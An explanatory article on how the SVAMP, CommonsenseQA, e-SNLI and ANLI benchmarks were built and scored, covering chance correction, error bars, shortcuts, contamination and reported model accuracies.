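# SVAMP, CommonsenseQA, e-SNLI and ANLI: what four reasoning benchmarks measure in language models

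## The three tasks and how answers are scored

SVAMP, CommonsenseQA, e-SNLI and ANLI are public collections of short English problems, released between 2018 and 2021, that serve as benchmarks (standard tests) for comparing language models. SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday life. In e-SNLI and ANLI, the model has to judge how two texts relate. Researchers often use these benchmarks on small models, which here means models with up to about ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used all four in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* to measure what small models could learn from a large one. People commonly read the percentage of correct answers on each benchmark as a measure of reasoning. Whether they should depends on what the problems require and how the percentage is produced.

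### One item of each kind

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, created SVAMP by making small changes to existing problems. In their opening example, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3 of his; the question is how many Jack has now. A solver has to work out which numbers matter (Mary's 5 does not) and which operation the story describes, then subtract 3 from 8. The arithmetic never goes beyond fourth grade, and no problem needs more than two operations, so most of the difficulty is in understanding the text.

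For CommonsenseQA, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) paid online crowd workers to write questions around concepts from a graph of everyday knowledge. One question is where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. To choose "waterfall", a reader needs to know that an upright cup catches only what comes down from above and that sunshine rules out rain, neither of which is in the question. Bridges and valleys are associated with rivers about as readily as waterfalls are, so word association alone should not be enough to find the answer. Wrong options of this kind are called distractors.

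The remaining task, natural language inference (NLI), is to decide whether one text, the premise, entails a second text, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. In one item from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), the premise is that an adult dressed in black holds a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, because someone holding a stick is not empty-handed. e-SNLI is distinctive in that people wrote such unstated steps down as explanations.

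Entailment in this sense is looser than entailment in logic, because an NLI label records what a sensible reader would conclude using ordinary background knowledge and some shared assumptions. The pairs in e-SNLI come from an earlier dataset, SNLI, for which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed workers the caption of a photo without the photo. The workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, a worker might write that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). The couch sentence contradicts the caption only because both describe the same photo. Similarly, Bowman and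 colleagues explain that a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific conflicts with one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic if both concern a single event, and that the pair is otherwise neutral.

ANLI keeps the three labels and uses longer premises, called contexts. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked their writers for hypotheses that would fool a model, and described the labels to them as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither.

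### The four datasets side by side

| Dataset | Items | Answer format | Who wrote the items | Did a model take part in the writing? | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 1,000 | A number, computed from an arithmetic expression | The dataset's authors and their colleagues | No | None from options; 11.7% for always using the commonest equation form |
| CommonsenseQA | 12,247 | One of five options | Crowd workers | No | 20% |
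| e-SNLI | About 569,000 | One of three labels, with a written explanation | Crowd workers, starting from photo captions | No | 33% |
| ANLI | 169,265 | One of three labels | Crowd workers, starting from Wikipedia, news, fiction and other texts | Yes, as the opponent to fool | 33% |

The totals are slightly misleading because most items in the three larger datasets are for training. The e-SNLI test set has 9,824 pairs and the ANLI test set has 3,200. Hsieh and colleagues did not have the correct answers to the official CommonsenseQA test questions, so they scored their models on the 1,221 validation questions instead.

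Papers that use the same benchmark don't always test on the same questions. Patel and colleagues trained models on other collections and tested them on all 1,000 SVAMP problems, whereas Hsieh and colleagues trained on 720 of the problems, kept 80 for validation and tested on 200. ANLI has three rounds of increasing difficulty. Hsieh and colleagues used only the first, while Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, used the development set of the third, so the two papers have no ANLI test questions in common.

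### From answers to a score

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model answers correctly. A model with 130 right answers out of 200 has an accuracy of 65%.

The tasks differ in what counts as an answer. SVAMP's original metric is execution accuracy. The model produces an expression such as 8 − 3, and the scorer evaluates it and checks whether the result matches the recorded answer. Because only the value counts, a model could get full credit on the problem about the pens by copying the number of pens Mary started with, which is 5, the same as the right answer.

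When a task supplies options or labels, the scorer often doesn't need a written answer. Madaan and colleagues listed the choices in the prompt, each with a letter, and took the letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for multiple-choice questions. Scoring this way takes little compute and makes the model's choice unambiguous, but it produces no reasoning text to inspect.

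The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. It is 1/5 for CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 1/3 for a task with three balanced labels. SVAMP has no answer options, so the nearest equivalent is the 11.7% accuracy that Patel and colleagues obtained by always choosing the most frequent equation template (an equation with its numbers blanked out).

Because chance levels differ, equal accuracies on two benchmarks are not equal achievements. The usual remedy is the correction for guessing. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If c is the chance level, its accuracy will be

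A = k + (1 − k)c,

and solving for k gives

k = (A − c)/(1 − c).

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 60% on CommonsenseQA becomes (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.50. On ANLI the same 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.40. The corrected score is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect result. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, uses an equivalent rule that gives one point for each right answer and deducts 1/(n − 1) points for each wrong one, where n is the number of options. With 60 right and 40 wrong answers on five-option questions, that makes 60 − 40/4 = 50 points out of 100, as before. *MuseBench* (2026) applies the correction to each question separately because the number of options varies.

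Accuracy below chance gives a negative corrected score, as has happened on ANLI. In 2019, the RoBERTa models that ANLI's second-round writers had been trying to fool scored 19.3% on that round's test set, or about −0.21 after correction for chance.

The correction is weak because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If a model can rule out three of the five options and guesses at random between the other two, its accuracy is 50%. The corrected score implies that it knows 37.5% of the answers, although it knows none of them for certain.

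There is also noise. A test set is a sample of the questions that somebody could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score. For answers that are simply right or wrong it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. For 65% on 200 SVAMP problems this gives √(0.65 × 0.35/200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from about 58% to 72%. At the same accuracy the standard error would be 1.4 points on the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, 0.8 on the full ANLI test set and 0.5 on e-SNLI.

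The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error of both. If both score near 65% on those 200 problems, and only their overall scores are known, the gap must exceed about nine points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Miller advises comparing the models question by question, which removes the noise that comes from some questions being hard for both. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to between six and seven points, which is still larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

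These figures are probably too optimistic for SVAMP, because the formula treats the items as independent. All 1,000 SVAMP problems are based on 100 seed problems, so a model that misunderstands one seed may fail on all the problems based on it. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error. Scores can also vary between runs if the model picks its words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, two runs of one model can then differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

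### Fine-tuning and prompting

A model can be tested after fine-tuning or by prompting. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of one task, usually from the benchmark's own training set, and adjusting its parameters to make its outputs match the labels. e-SNLI provides 549,367 labelled pairs for this. In prompting, the tester leaves the parameters unchanged and describes the task in the model's input, either with no solved examples (zero-shot) or with a few (few-shot). In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples include intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps as well as its answer. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of calculating how much more carpet is needed for an 11-by-15-foot room when the owner already has 16 square feet. The model first writes that area is length times width, then subtracts 16 from the product.

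A score of 65% means different things for a fine-tuned model and a prompted one. Training and test items usually come from the same pool of writers working under the same instructions, so a fine-tuned model can benefit from anything the two sets share, including turns of phrase. A prompted model that has never trained on the benchmark must rely on abilities it learned elsewhere. It can also lose points merely by misinterpreting what kind of answer is expected. Madaan and colleagues saw this in 2024 with six models from the Llama and Mistral families, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. Without examples, the models did poorly on SNLI and ANLI. A single solved example improved their scores significantly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. One example can hardly teach a model to draw inferences, so the zero-shot scores must have understated what the models could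 do.

The best model that Patel and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 43.8% on SVAMP after training on two older collections of word problems, and about 65% after they added some SVAMP problems to the training data. The gain may reflect better reading of word problems or greater familiarity with the kinds of changes SVAMP makes to them, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Larger models do not always score higher. Hsieh and colleagues trained a T5 model of 220 million parameters on e-SNLI, and it outscored PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters that they had only prompted. The result is unlikely to mean that the smaller model reasons better.

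The two conditions are hard to separate in practice, because a general-purpose model's training data may contain examples of the test task. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports a search of the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of RTE, an older NLI task, and Vicuna improved on LLaMA by 10.6% on that task. Alpaca's data contained none, and it improved by 3.1%. With only two models, this is suggestive at best. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called train-before-test, which trains every model on the task before comparing them. For reasoning tasks, however, the results can depend heavily on which training set the tester chooses.

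### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern in the data that lets a model answer an item correctly without making the inference the item is meant to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The clearest demonstration comes from NLI, where *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple text classifier that saw only the hypotheses, without the premises needed to make an inference. Always choosing the most common label would have given it 34.3% on SNLI. Camburu and colleagues put the accuracy of such a hypothesis-only model at 67%, helped by words like "sleeping", which appear mostly in contradictions. Correcting for guessing still leaves a score of about 0.50, as if the model knew half the answers. For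 this reason, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues for using the hypothesis-only score as the baseline instead of the score from always choosing the most common label. Arithmetic word problems can contain shortcuts too. When Patel and colleagues deleted the questions from an older set of problems, leaving only the stories, their best model still gave the expected answer to 77.7% of them.

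Accuracy counts all correct answers equally, whether the model reached them by a lucky guess, a shortcut or sound inference. In each of the four datasets, a correct answer is stronger evidence of reasoning if the model would still be right after someone changed the item so that the shortcut and the inference led to different answers.

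## SVAMP: arithmetic problems made by small changes

Patel and colleagues created SVAMP because they doubted that elementary arithmetic word problems were solved. By 2020 many researchers thought they were and had moved on to harder mathematics. Before writing new problems, Patel and colleagues examined what a model needed to do to solve those in the existing collections.

### Right answers without the question

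Patel and colleagues used two English collections, MAWPS and ASDiv-A. MAWPS, from 2016, combines problems from several older sets. *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?* (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues, 2022) puts its size at 3,320 problems, some of which need several equations. Patel and colleagues used 2,373 arithmetic problems from it. ASDiv-A is the arithmetic part of ASDiv, a 2020 collection with more varied wording, and has 1,218 problems, most of them for fourth grade or below.

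The models in these experiments translate a problem into an expression, and Sundaram and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. A solver can pick an equation template and fill in the numbers from the text, but it then cannot solve problems that need a template it didn't see in training. It can also build an expression tree, which has numbers at the tips of its branches and an operator wherever branches join, and this lets it form new combinations. The best model, Graph2Tree, turns the text into a graph and outputs a tree. With word representations from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, it had 143 million parameters and scored 88.7% on MAWPS and 82.2% on ASDiv-A.

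Patel and colleagues trained Graph2Tree on complete problems, then tested it on problems with the questions deleted. It still scored 77.7% on MAWPS and 64.4% on ASDiv-A.

Some of this is reasonable. If a girl has ten apples and eats four, most people can guess the question. The result also doesn't prove that the model ignored the question when it had one. To check, Patel and colleagues separated the problems Graph2Tree could solve without the question from those it couldn't. With the question restored, it solved 71.0% of the second group on MAWPS and 63.3% on ASDiv-A, so it made some use of the question. But of its 82.2% accuracy on ASDiv-A, about 60 percentage points came from problems it could solve without the question.

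In the second experiment, Patel and colleagues tested a model that had no information about word order. They removed the part of a simple network that reads a sentence in sequence, so the network processed each word separately and could not distinguish "Jack gave Mary" from "Mary gave Jack". It still solved 77.9% of MAWPS and 51.2% of ASDiv-A. Always choosing the most frequent equation template would have solved 17.7% and 21.2%.

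The model usually managed this by relying on a single word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, and the model put all its weight on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. Patel and colleagues then changed the problem so that John delivers 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, and the question is how many houses he visited. The model again relied on "every" and multiplied, which gave 72 houses instead of 8. Patel and colleagues argued that a collection on which such a model gets 77.9% can't show whether a model understands word problems. They did not claim that the better models worked this way too.

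### Nine ways to change a problem

SVAMP's seed problems come from ASDiv-A, which seemed better than MAWPS. The Graph2Tree model scored 82% on MAWPS after training on ASDiv-A, but 73% on ASDiv-A after training on MAWPS. Patel and colleagues kept only problems of at most 40 words that a single operation could solve, and dropped a few rare types. They grouped the remaining 1,004 problems by operation, clustered each group by similarity, and took the problem nearest the centre of each cluster. This gave 100 seeds: 28 for addition, 33 for subtraction, 19 for multiplication and 20 for division.

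The changes fall into three categories, and the pen problem (Jack has 8, Mary has 5, and he gives her 3) can illustrate all of them.

- *Question sensitivity* keeps the story and changes the question. If the question is how many pens Mary has now, the answer becomes 5 + 3 = 8.
- *Reasoning ability* changes the story so that the solver has to reason differently. If Mary gives 3 pens to Jack, he ends up with 8 + 3 = 11.
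- *Structural invariance* changes the presentation and leaves the answer alone. The story might begin with the gift and mention the starting numbers afterwards, and Jack still has 5 pens.

A model that copied Mary's starting number would get the original and the reordered version right and the other two wrong. The SVAMP score only partly reflects this pattern because each problem is counted separately. A model can get credit for some variations of a seed while failing the rest.

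Each category contains three kinds of variation. The counts below add up to more than 1,000 because a problem can combine several kinds.

| Category | Variation | Example of the change | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sensitivity | Same object, different structure | How many balloons two boys have together → how many more one has than the other | 325 |
| Question sensitivity | Different object, same structure | Number of pupils in a school → number of boys | 69 |
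| Question sensitivity | Different object, different structure | Sacks of oranges after six days → oranges per day | 74 |
| Reasoning ability | Add relevant information | Hours of study in one day → hours of study over three days | 264 |
| Reasoning ability | Change information | Jack has 142 pencils and gives away 31 → Dorothy has 142 and receives 31 | 149 |
| Reasoning ability | Invert the operation | Oranges needed for 6 glasses of juice → glasses of juice from 12 oranges | 255 |
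| Structural invariance | Add irrelevant information | Jack gives pencils to Dorothy → the same, but Dorothy already had 50 | 281 |
| Structural invariance | Change the order of objects | 8 marbles and 3 stones → 3 stones and 8 marbles | 107 |
| Structural invariance | Change the order of phrases | 27 crackers, then the sharing → the sharing, then 27 crackers | 152 |

The writers followed written instructions on which variations to apply first and which to apply on top of others. In a trial, they all varied the same five seeds and mostly produced the same problems, apart from small differences in wording. They wrote 1,098 problems in all. Patel and colleagues discarded 98 that needed more than two operations, because ASDiv-A has none of those and they didn't want SVAMP to be harder merely for that reason. An outside volunteer then checked the grammar and logic of the remaining 1,000, but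 missed some faulty items. SVAMP's writers, unlike ANLI's, were not trying to fool a particular model.

SVAMP's problems closely resemble one another. The dataset scores 0.22 on a standard measure of lexical diversity, compared with 0.50 for ASDiv-A, whose creators considered diverse wording a mark of quality. The average number of operations per problem is nearly the same, at 1.24 in SVAMP and 1.23 in ASDiv-A.

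### What happened to the 2021 models

Patel and colleagues trained the models on MAWPS and ASDiv-A together and tested them on SVAMP. Accuracy fell by about half. The order-blind model, which had done well before, scored not far above a baseline that always predicts the most frequent template.

| Accuracy | MAWPS | ASDiv-A | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Tree | 88.7% | 82.2% | 43.8% |
| Graph2Tree, question removed | 77.7% | 64.4% | 30.8% |
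| Order-blind model | 77.9% | 51.2% | 18.3% |
| Most frequent equation template | 17.7% | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The columns are not quite comparable, because the models trained on other problems from each of the two older collections but on none from SVAMP. Some drop in accuracy was therefore likely anyway. But Graph2Tree still scored 73% or 82% when it trained on one of the older collections and was tested on the other, so unfamiliar problems can explain only a small part of its fall to 43.8% on SVAMP.

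Deleting the question lowers accuracy more on SVAMP because many of its problems share a story. If two problems differ only in the question, a model given only the story gives the same answer to both, and that answer can normally be right for at most one of them. Guessing from the story is much less effective on SVAMP, but it still works on some problems. Graph2Tree scored 30.8% without the question, about 70% of its score with the question (on ASDiv-A the proportion was 78%).

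Graph2Tree solved 78.3% of the SVAMP problems with two numbers but only 25.4% of those with three. When a problem has two numbers, the solver only has to choose the operation and perhaps the order, but a third number often means it must also decide which one to leave out. The published averages imply that roughly three quarters of SVAMP's problems need a single operation, while only about a third contain just two numbers, so at least 40% must contain an irrelevant number. Accuracy on ASDiv-A fell less, from 93.3% with two numbers to 59.0% with three.

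In one problem, there are 57 packages of 53 T-shirts each, as well as 34 trousers, and the task is to find the number of T-shirts. Graph2Tree multiplied 53 by 57 and then added the trousers. In another, David did 44 push-ups, 9 more than Zachary, and the model added 9 to 44 to find Zachary's total. When asked how many more boys than girls there were in a school with 34 girls and 841 boys, it subtracted the numbers in the order they appeared, which gives −807.

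### Why some changes made the set easier

To find out which variations were hardest for Graph2Tree, Patel and colleagues removed one category at a time and recalculated the model's accuracy on the remaining problems. If accuracy rose, the removed problems were harder than average for the model.

Removing the question-sensitivity problems raised accuracy by 13.7 points, and removing the structural-invariance problems raised it by 4.5. But removing the reasoning-ability problems lowered it by 3.3 points, as if changes to the reasoning had made SVAMP easier.

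One kind of variation, the inverted operation, explains almost all of this. Removing those 255 problems lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while removing either of the other two kinds in the category raised it. Patel and colleagues note that most of the inverted problems are almost indistinguishable from ones in ASDiv-A, which the model had trained on. For example, if the seed problem is to find how many oranges go into 6 glasses of juice at 2 oranges per glass, the inverted version is to find how many glasses 12 oranges will make, which is an ordinary division problem.

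The changes in accuracy are a little hard to read, because removing 325 problems naturally has more effect than removing 69. It is easier to work out how the model did on the removed problems themselves. If n of the 1,000 problems belong to a variation, and removing them changes the accuracy by Δ, then the accuracy on those n problems is

A = (1000 × 0.438 − (1000 − n)(0.438 + Δ))/n.

For the inverted operations, n is 255 and Δ is −0.102, which gives about 74%. The figure for problems with reordered phrases is about 62%. The other seven kinds are all between roughly 24% and 29%, so Graph2Tree did about equally badly on these whether the change involved the question, an extra number or the order of the objects. Many problems combine several variations, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each one, but they make it doubtful that the model had a special weakness for any one of the seven.

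### What a good score requires

SVAMP mainly tests whether a model can pick out the right quantities and operation. Originally, it didn't test calculation at all, because execution accuracy gave a model credit for writing the right expression, such as 53 × 57, even if it couldn't work out the product. Today's language models usually write out a solution and a final number, so they do have to calculate, but the sums are easy. Larger numbers are harder for small models. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.7% on SVAMP but only 35.0% on GSM-Hard, a later set of school problems with deliberately large numbers.

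SVAMP also does not test long chains of reasoning, because its problems need at most two operations. GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school problems, requires between two and eight steps. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that training small models on GSM8K carries over well to SVAMP, while models trained on SVAMP do poorly on GSM8K. This would be expected if SVAMP requires only some of the skills that GSM8K does.

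Patel and colleagues meant SVAMP to test models trained on other collections, and hoped that real advances would show up as good scores without training on SVAMP itself. When they did train on it, they divided the 100 seeds into five sets and kept all the variations of a seed together, so that no test problem had a variation of the same seed in the training data. The rise from 43.8% to about 65% therefore can't come from remembering other versions of the test problems, though the model may well have learned that SVAMP problems tend to contain a number to ignore. A random split is less strict because it puts variations of the same seed in both the training and test data.

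### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3 had already reached 66% on SVAMP by 2022. The large models of early 2025 solved nearly all the problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested 24 of these models on 273 SVAMP problems, after removing or correcting faulty ones. OpenAI's o1, at its high-effort setting, made no errors, and the weakest model made 13, scoring just over 95%.

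Strohmaier and colleagues, who approach the subject from mathematics education, found a slightly lower plateau. They gave five OpenAI models 100 SVAMP problems, five times each, and judged the answers by hand. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 78.6%, GPT-4o-mini 93.2%, GPT-4.1 92.6%, o3 91.6% and GPT-5 92.4%. The plateau has little to do with arithmetic, because nine of the 100 problems make no sense as written. On those, the judges required a model to point out the flaw or repair the problem, so a model that only calculated would have scored 91% even with perfect arithmetic.

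Strohmaier and colleagues conclude from their wider study that language models solve word problems without making sense of them. They think the models go straight from the text to a calculation without picturing the situation, as pupils do when they have learned how classroom word problems usually work. SVAMP can't settle this, because most of its problems can be solved that way. But some of the study's other results suggest that models do more. One classic problem asks how many 1-metre planks someone can saw from 2.5-metre planks, where simple division gives too many because the half-metre offcuts are useless. On problems like this, which require real-world knowledge, o3 took the circumstances into account in 85% of its answers, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The o3 result is hard to explain if the model attended only to the numbers and keywords. However, o3 also calculated answers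 to 29% of the nonsensical problems without remarking on anything odd.

Scores are still spread out among small models. The table combines results from Ma and colleagues with results from *LoOPSD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Fan and colleagues limited each model to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before its answer. The last column shows the best score they obtained with any of the further training methods they compared.

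| Model | Ma and colleagues, August 2026 | Fan and colleagues, October 2026 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | – | 71.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.3% (Instruct version) | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.8% | 76.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.2% (thinking mode) | 89.3% | 94.0% |

The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, which predicts the score poorly. Qwen3-4B beats Llama-3.1-8B by more than 11 points in the tests by Ma and colleagues, and Llama's 3-billion and 8-billion models score almost the same.

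The limit on reasoning length probably affects scores a good deal. Qwen3-8B scored 97.2% in one paper and 89.3% in the other, although the two also used different prompts and settings. Fan and colleagues provide better evidence with one of the training methods they tried, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes when instructed to reason concisely. A single short round of this training raised Qwen3-1.7B from 71.3% to 88.3%. The model had probably been running out of space on problems it could already solve, since it is unlikely to have learned much arithmetic in that time.

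Automatic scoring can lower a result too. Ma and colleagues find the final answer by searching for a fixed marker in the output, and acknowledge that an answer in the wrong format may be misread. That could partly explain why the DeepSeek model comes last in their column, but they don't report how often it happened.

Much smaller models still score about what the best model did in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* reports 44.3% for Galactica-125M and 46.6% for CodeGen-350M, both after training on SVAMP. Graph2Tree, which is similar in size, scored 43.8% without training on SVAMP and about 65% with it. The splits differ, but at this size a network designed for word problems was evidently no worse than a general language model is now. *Trajectory as the Teacher* (2026) reports an even lower score for an experimental 1.3-billion-parameter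 model that produces text in a few steps instead of word by word. Even with eight attempts at each problem, it solved only 24.2%.

*Trajectory as the Teacher* uses a now-common split of SVAMP, with 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. It compares two training methods whose scores differ by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and does not count that as an improvement, because the sampling noise is larger. With 300 test problems, the standard error is 1.7 points even at 90% accuracy. Several of the gaps near the top of the table above are only a few points.

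## CommonsenseQA: questions built from a graph of everyday knowledge

Unlike an SVAMP problem, which contains every number the solver needs, a CommonsenseQA question leaves out the facts needed to answer it. Talmor and colleagues wanted thousands of questions that people could answer without looking anything up but that a model could not answer by word association. They built the questions from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge.

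### From the graph to a question

ConceptNet is a graph whose nodes are concepts, written as words or short phrases, and whose edges are labelled relations between them. Each fact is a triple, such as (gambler, CapableOf, lose money). Talmor and colleagues started with a version that had 32 million triples. They discarded very general relations, like RelatedTo, and relations that other researchers had already studied a lot, like IsA. They also dropped triples in which either concept was longer than four words or not in English, or in which the two concepts had nearly the same spelling. This left 236,208 triples with 22 relations.

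They then looked for groups of three triples with the same source concept and the same relation. For the source concept "river" and the relation AtLocation, one group has the target concepts waterfall, bridge and valley. There were about 43,000 such groups.

A crowd worker saw the source concept and the three targets, but not the relation, and wrote three questions. Each had to mention the source concept and have only one of the targets as its answer:

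- *Waterfall:* where on a river a person can catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day
- *Bridge:* where to stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet
- *Valley:* where someone is who is crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body

All three questions offer waterfall, bridge and valley as options, and each is the right answer once. The worker then added two more distractors to each question. One came from ConceptNet and had the same relation to the source concept, and the other was the worker's own, meant to seem plausible but be easy for a person to reject. These were pebble and mountain for the first question, stream and bottom for the second, and bank and island for the third. The instructions ruled out words that would give the answer away, such as "open" when the answer is "door". No model was used in this process, whereas writers for the later CommonsenseQA 2.0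 tried to write questions that a model would get wrong.

Two other workers then tried to answer each question or marked it as unanswerable. Talmor and colleagues kept a question if at least one of the two chose the intended answer, and this check removed 15% of the questions. The rule was lenient, because a question could stay even if the two workers disagreed. If both had guessed at random among the five options, at least one would have been right 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. An answer can fit its question loosely, as in the valley question, where wet feet hardly suggest a valley more than a bank.

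Workers wrote 16,242 questions, and 12,247 ended up in the dataset, at a cost of 33 cents each. Although 122 people wrote questions, ten of them wrote more than 85%. A model fine-tuned on the training questions can therefore learn the habits of the same people who wrote most of the test questions.

### What the questions ask about

The AtLocation relation accounts for 47.3% of the questions, Causes for 17.3%, CapableOf for 9.4% and Antonym for 8.5%. One AtLocation question asks where a person would not want a fox. The answer is hen house, and the distractors include England and the mountains. The relation is only a rough guide to a question's content, because the writers never saw it. For example, a question about what audiences clap for came from an AtLocation triple but is about social convention.

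Talmor and colleagues therefore took 100 questions from the development set and noted which kinds of knowledge a person would use to answer them.

| Skill | What the person has to know | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | What is usually found near what | 41% |
| Cause and effect | What causes what | 23% |
| Parts | What something contains | 23% |
| Purpose | What something is for | 18% |
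| Class membership | What larger class something belongs to | 17% |
| Social | What convention leads people to expect | 15% |
| Activity | What people do in a given setting | 8% |
| Definition | What a word means | 6% |
| Preconditions | What must be true before something can happen | 3% |

They counted 1.75 skills per question on average, so most questions need only one or two steps.

### Easy questions with random distractors

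In 2018 the best model, Google's BERT-large, scored 55.9% on the test set after fine-tuning. People scored 88.9% on 100 questions, with a standard error of about three points. Each human answer was the majority choice of five workers, so a single person would probably have scored lower.

Talmor and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which they replaced the distractors with concepts picked at random from ConceptNet.

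| Test accuracy | Random split | Split by concept | Random split, random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 55.9% | 63.6% | 92.3% |
| GPT (OpenAI's first) | 45.5% | 55.5% | 87.2% |
| Trained model using averaged word vectors | 31.5% | 34.2% | 74.8% |
| Option with the closest word vector, no training | 29.1% | 30.3% | 54.0% |
| People | 88.9% | – | – |

With random distractors, BERT-large scored higher than people had with the real ones. Even a model that averaged the question's word vectors, and so ignored word order, got 74.8%. If the other options have nothing to do with rivers, the word "river" is enough to find "waterfall". Most of CommonsenseQA's difficulty therefore comes from the distractors. BERT-large's 55.9% with the real distractors reflects how well it chose among concepts that all fit the topic.

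The table also has results for two ways of splitting the data into training, development and test sets. The split by concept keeps all questions with the same source concept together, so a model tested on river questions has not trained on any. The random split can put questions with the same source concept in different sets. This overlap made the test harder, by about five points on average for the trained models and by eight to ten for BERT-large and GPT. Such overlap usually makes a test easier, which is why SVAMP kept all variations of a seed together.

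Talmor and colleagues suspect that the models memorized which answer went with which source concept. A model that has learned to connect "river" with "waterfall" may then be asked the bridge question, where "waterfall" is again an option but is wrong. The researchers made the random split the main one because it was harder.

The random split could also help a model. If the waterfall and bridge questions are both in the training set, the answer to the group's third question has to be valley. With 80% of the data used for training, a test question from a complete group has roughly a 64% chance (0.8²) of having both its companions in the training set. The 2018 models evidently gained little from this, since they did worse on the random split, but a model that memorizes more of its training data might gain more.

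### Where BERT-large failed

Talmor and colleagues sorted 100 development questions by what made them easy or hard for BERT-large. A question could belong to several categories.

| Category | Example | BERT-large's accuracy | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface clues | Someone who laughs at a surprise has a good sense of humor | 77.7% | 35% |
| Negation or antonyms | Where to store a pillow case that is not in use | 42.8% | 7% |
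| Factual knowledge | How many hours there are in a day | 38.4% | 13% |
| Granularity | A toy car is in a child's room, not just in the "own home" | 35.4% | 31% |
| Two conditions | Something cool and sweet on a hot day is ice cream, not fresh cake | 23.8% | 23% |

BERT-large did worst when an answer had to meet two conditions and a distractor met one of them. For example, cake is sweet but not cool. In the question about the cup, a bridge is on a river but doesn't pour water into the cup. The model's accuracy on these questions was 23.8%, close to the chance level of 20%, but this figure is rough because it comes from about 23 questions. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) is a new test of combined conditions, in which each option joins two statements with "and", "or" or "neither/nor".

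The granularity errors are harder to interpret. It isn't false to say that a toy car is likely to be in its owner's home. To be marked correct, a model has to know that it should choose the most specific answer, which is more a convention of the test than a fact about toy cars.

### Stored knowledge and inference

A model may get a question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it fails to use a fact it has. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *CIKQA*, tried to separate the two by attaching related facts from knowledge graphs to questions from four commonsense tasks, including CommonsenseQA reduced to two options. Five people judged whether the facts were enough to answer each question. On the questions with enough facts, a small BERT model that read them scored 15.3 points higher than one that didn't. With all the automatically retrieved facts, good and bad, the gain was only 4.2 points.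 Missing knowledge thus seems to explain a fair share of the errors. But CommonsenseQA contributed only 598 of the 14,599 questions, so the result mainly concerns the other three tasks.

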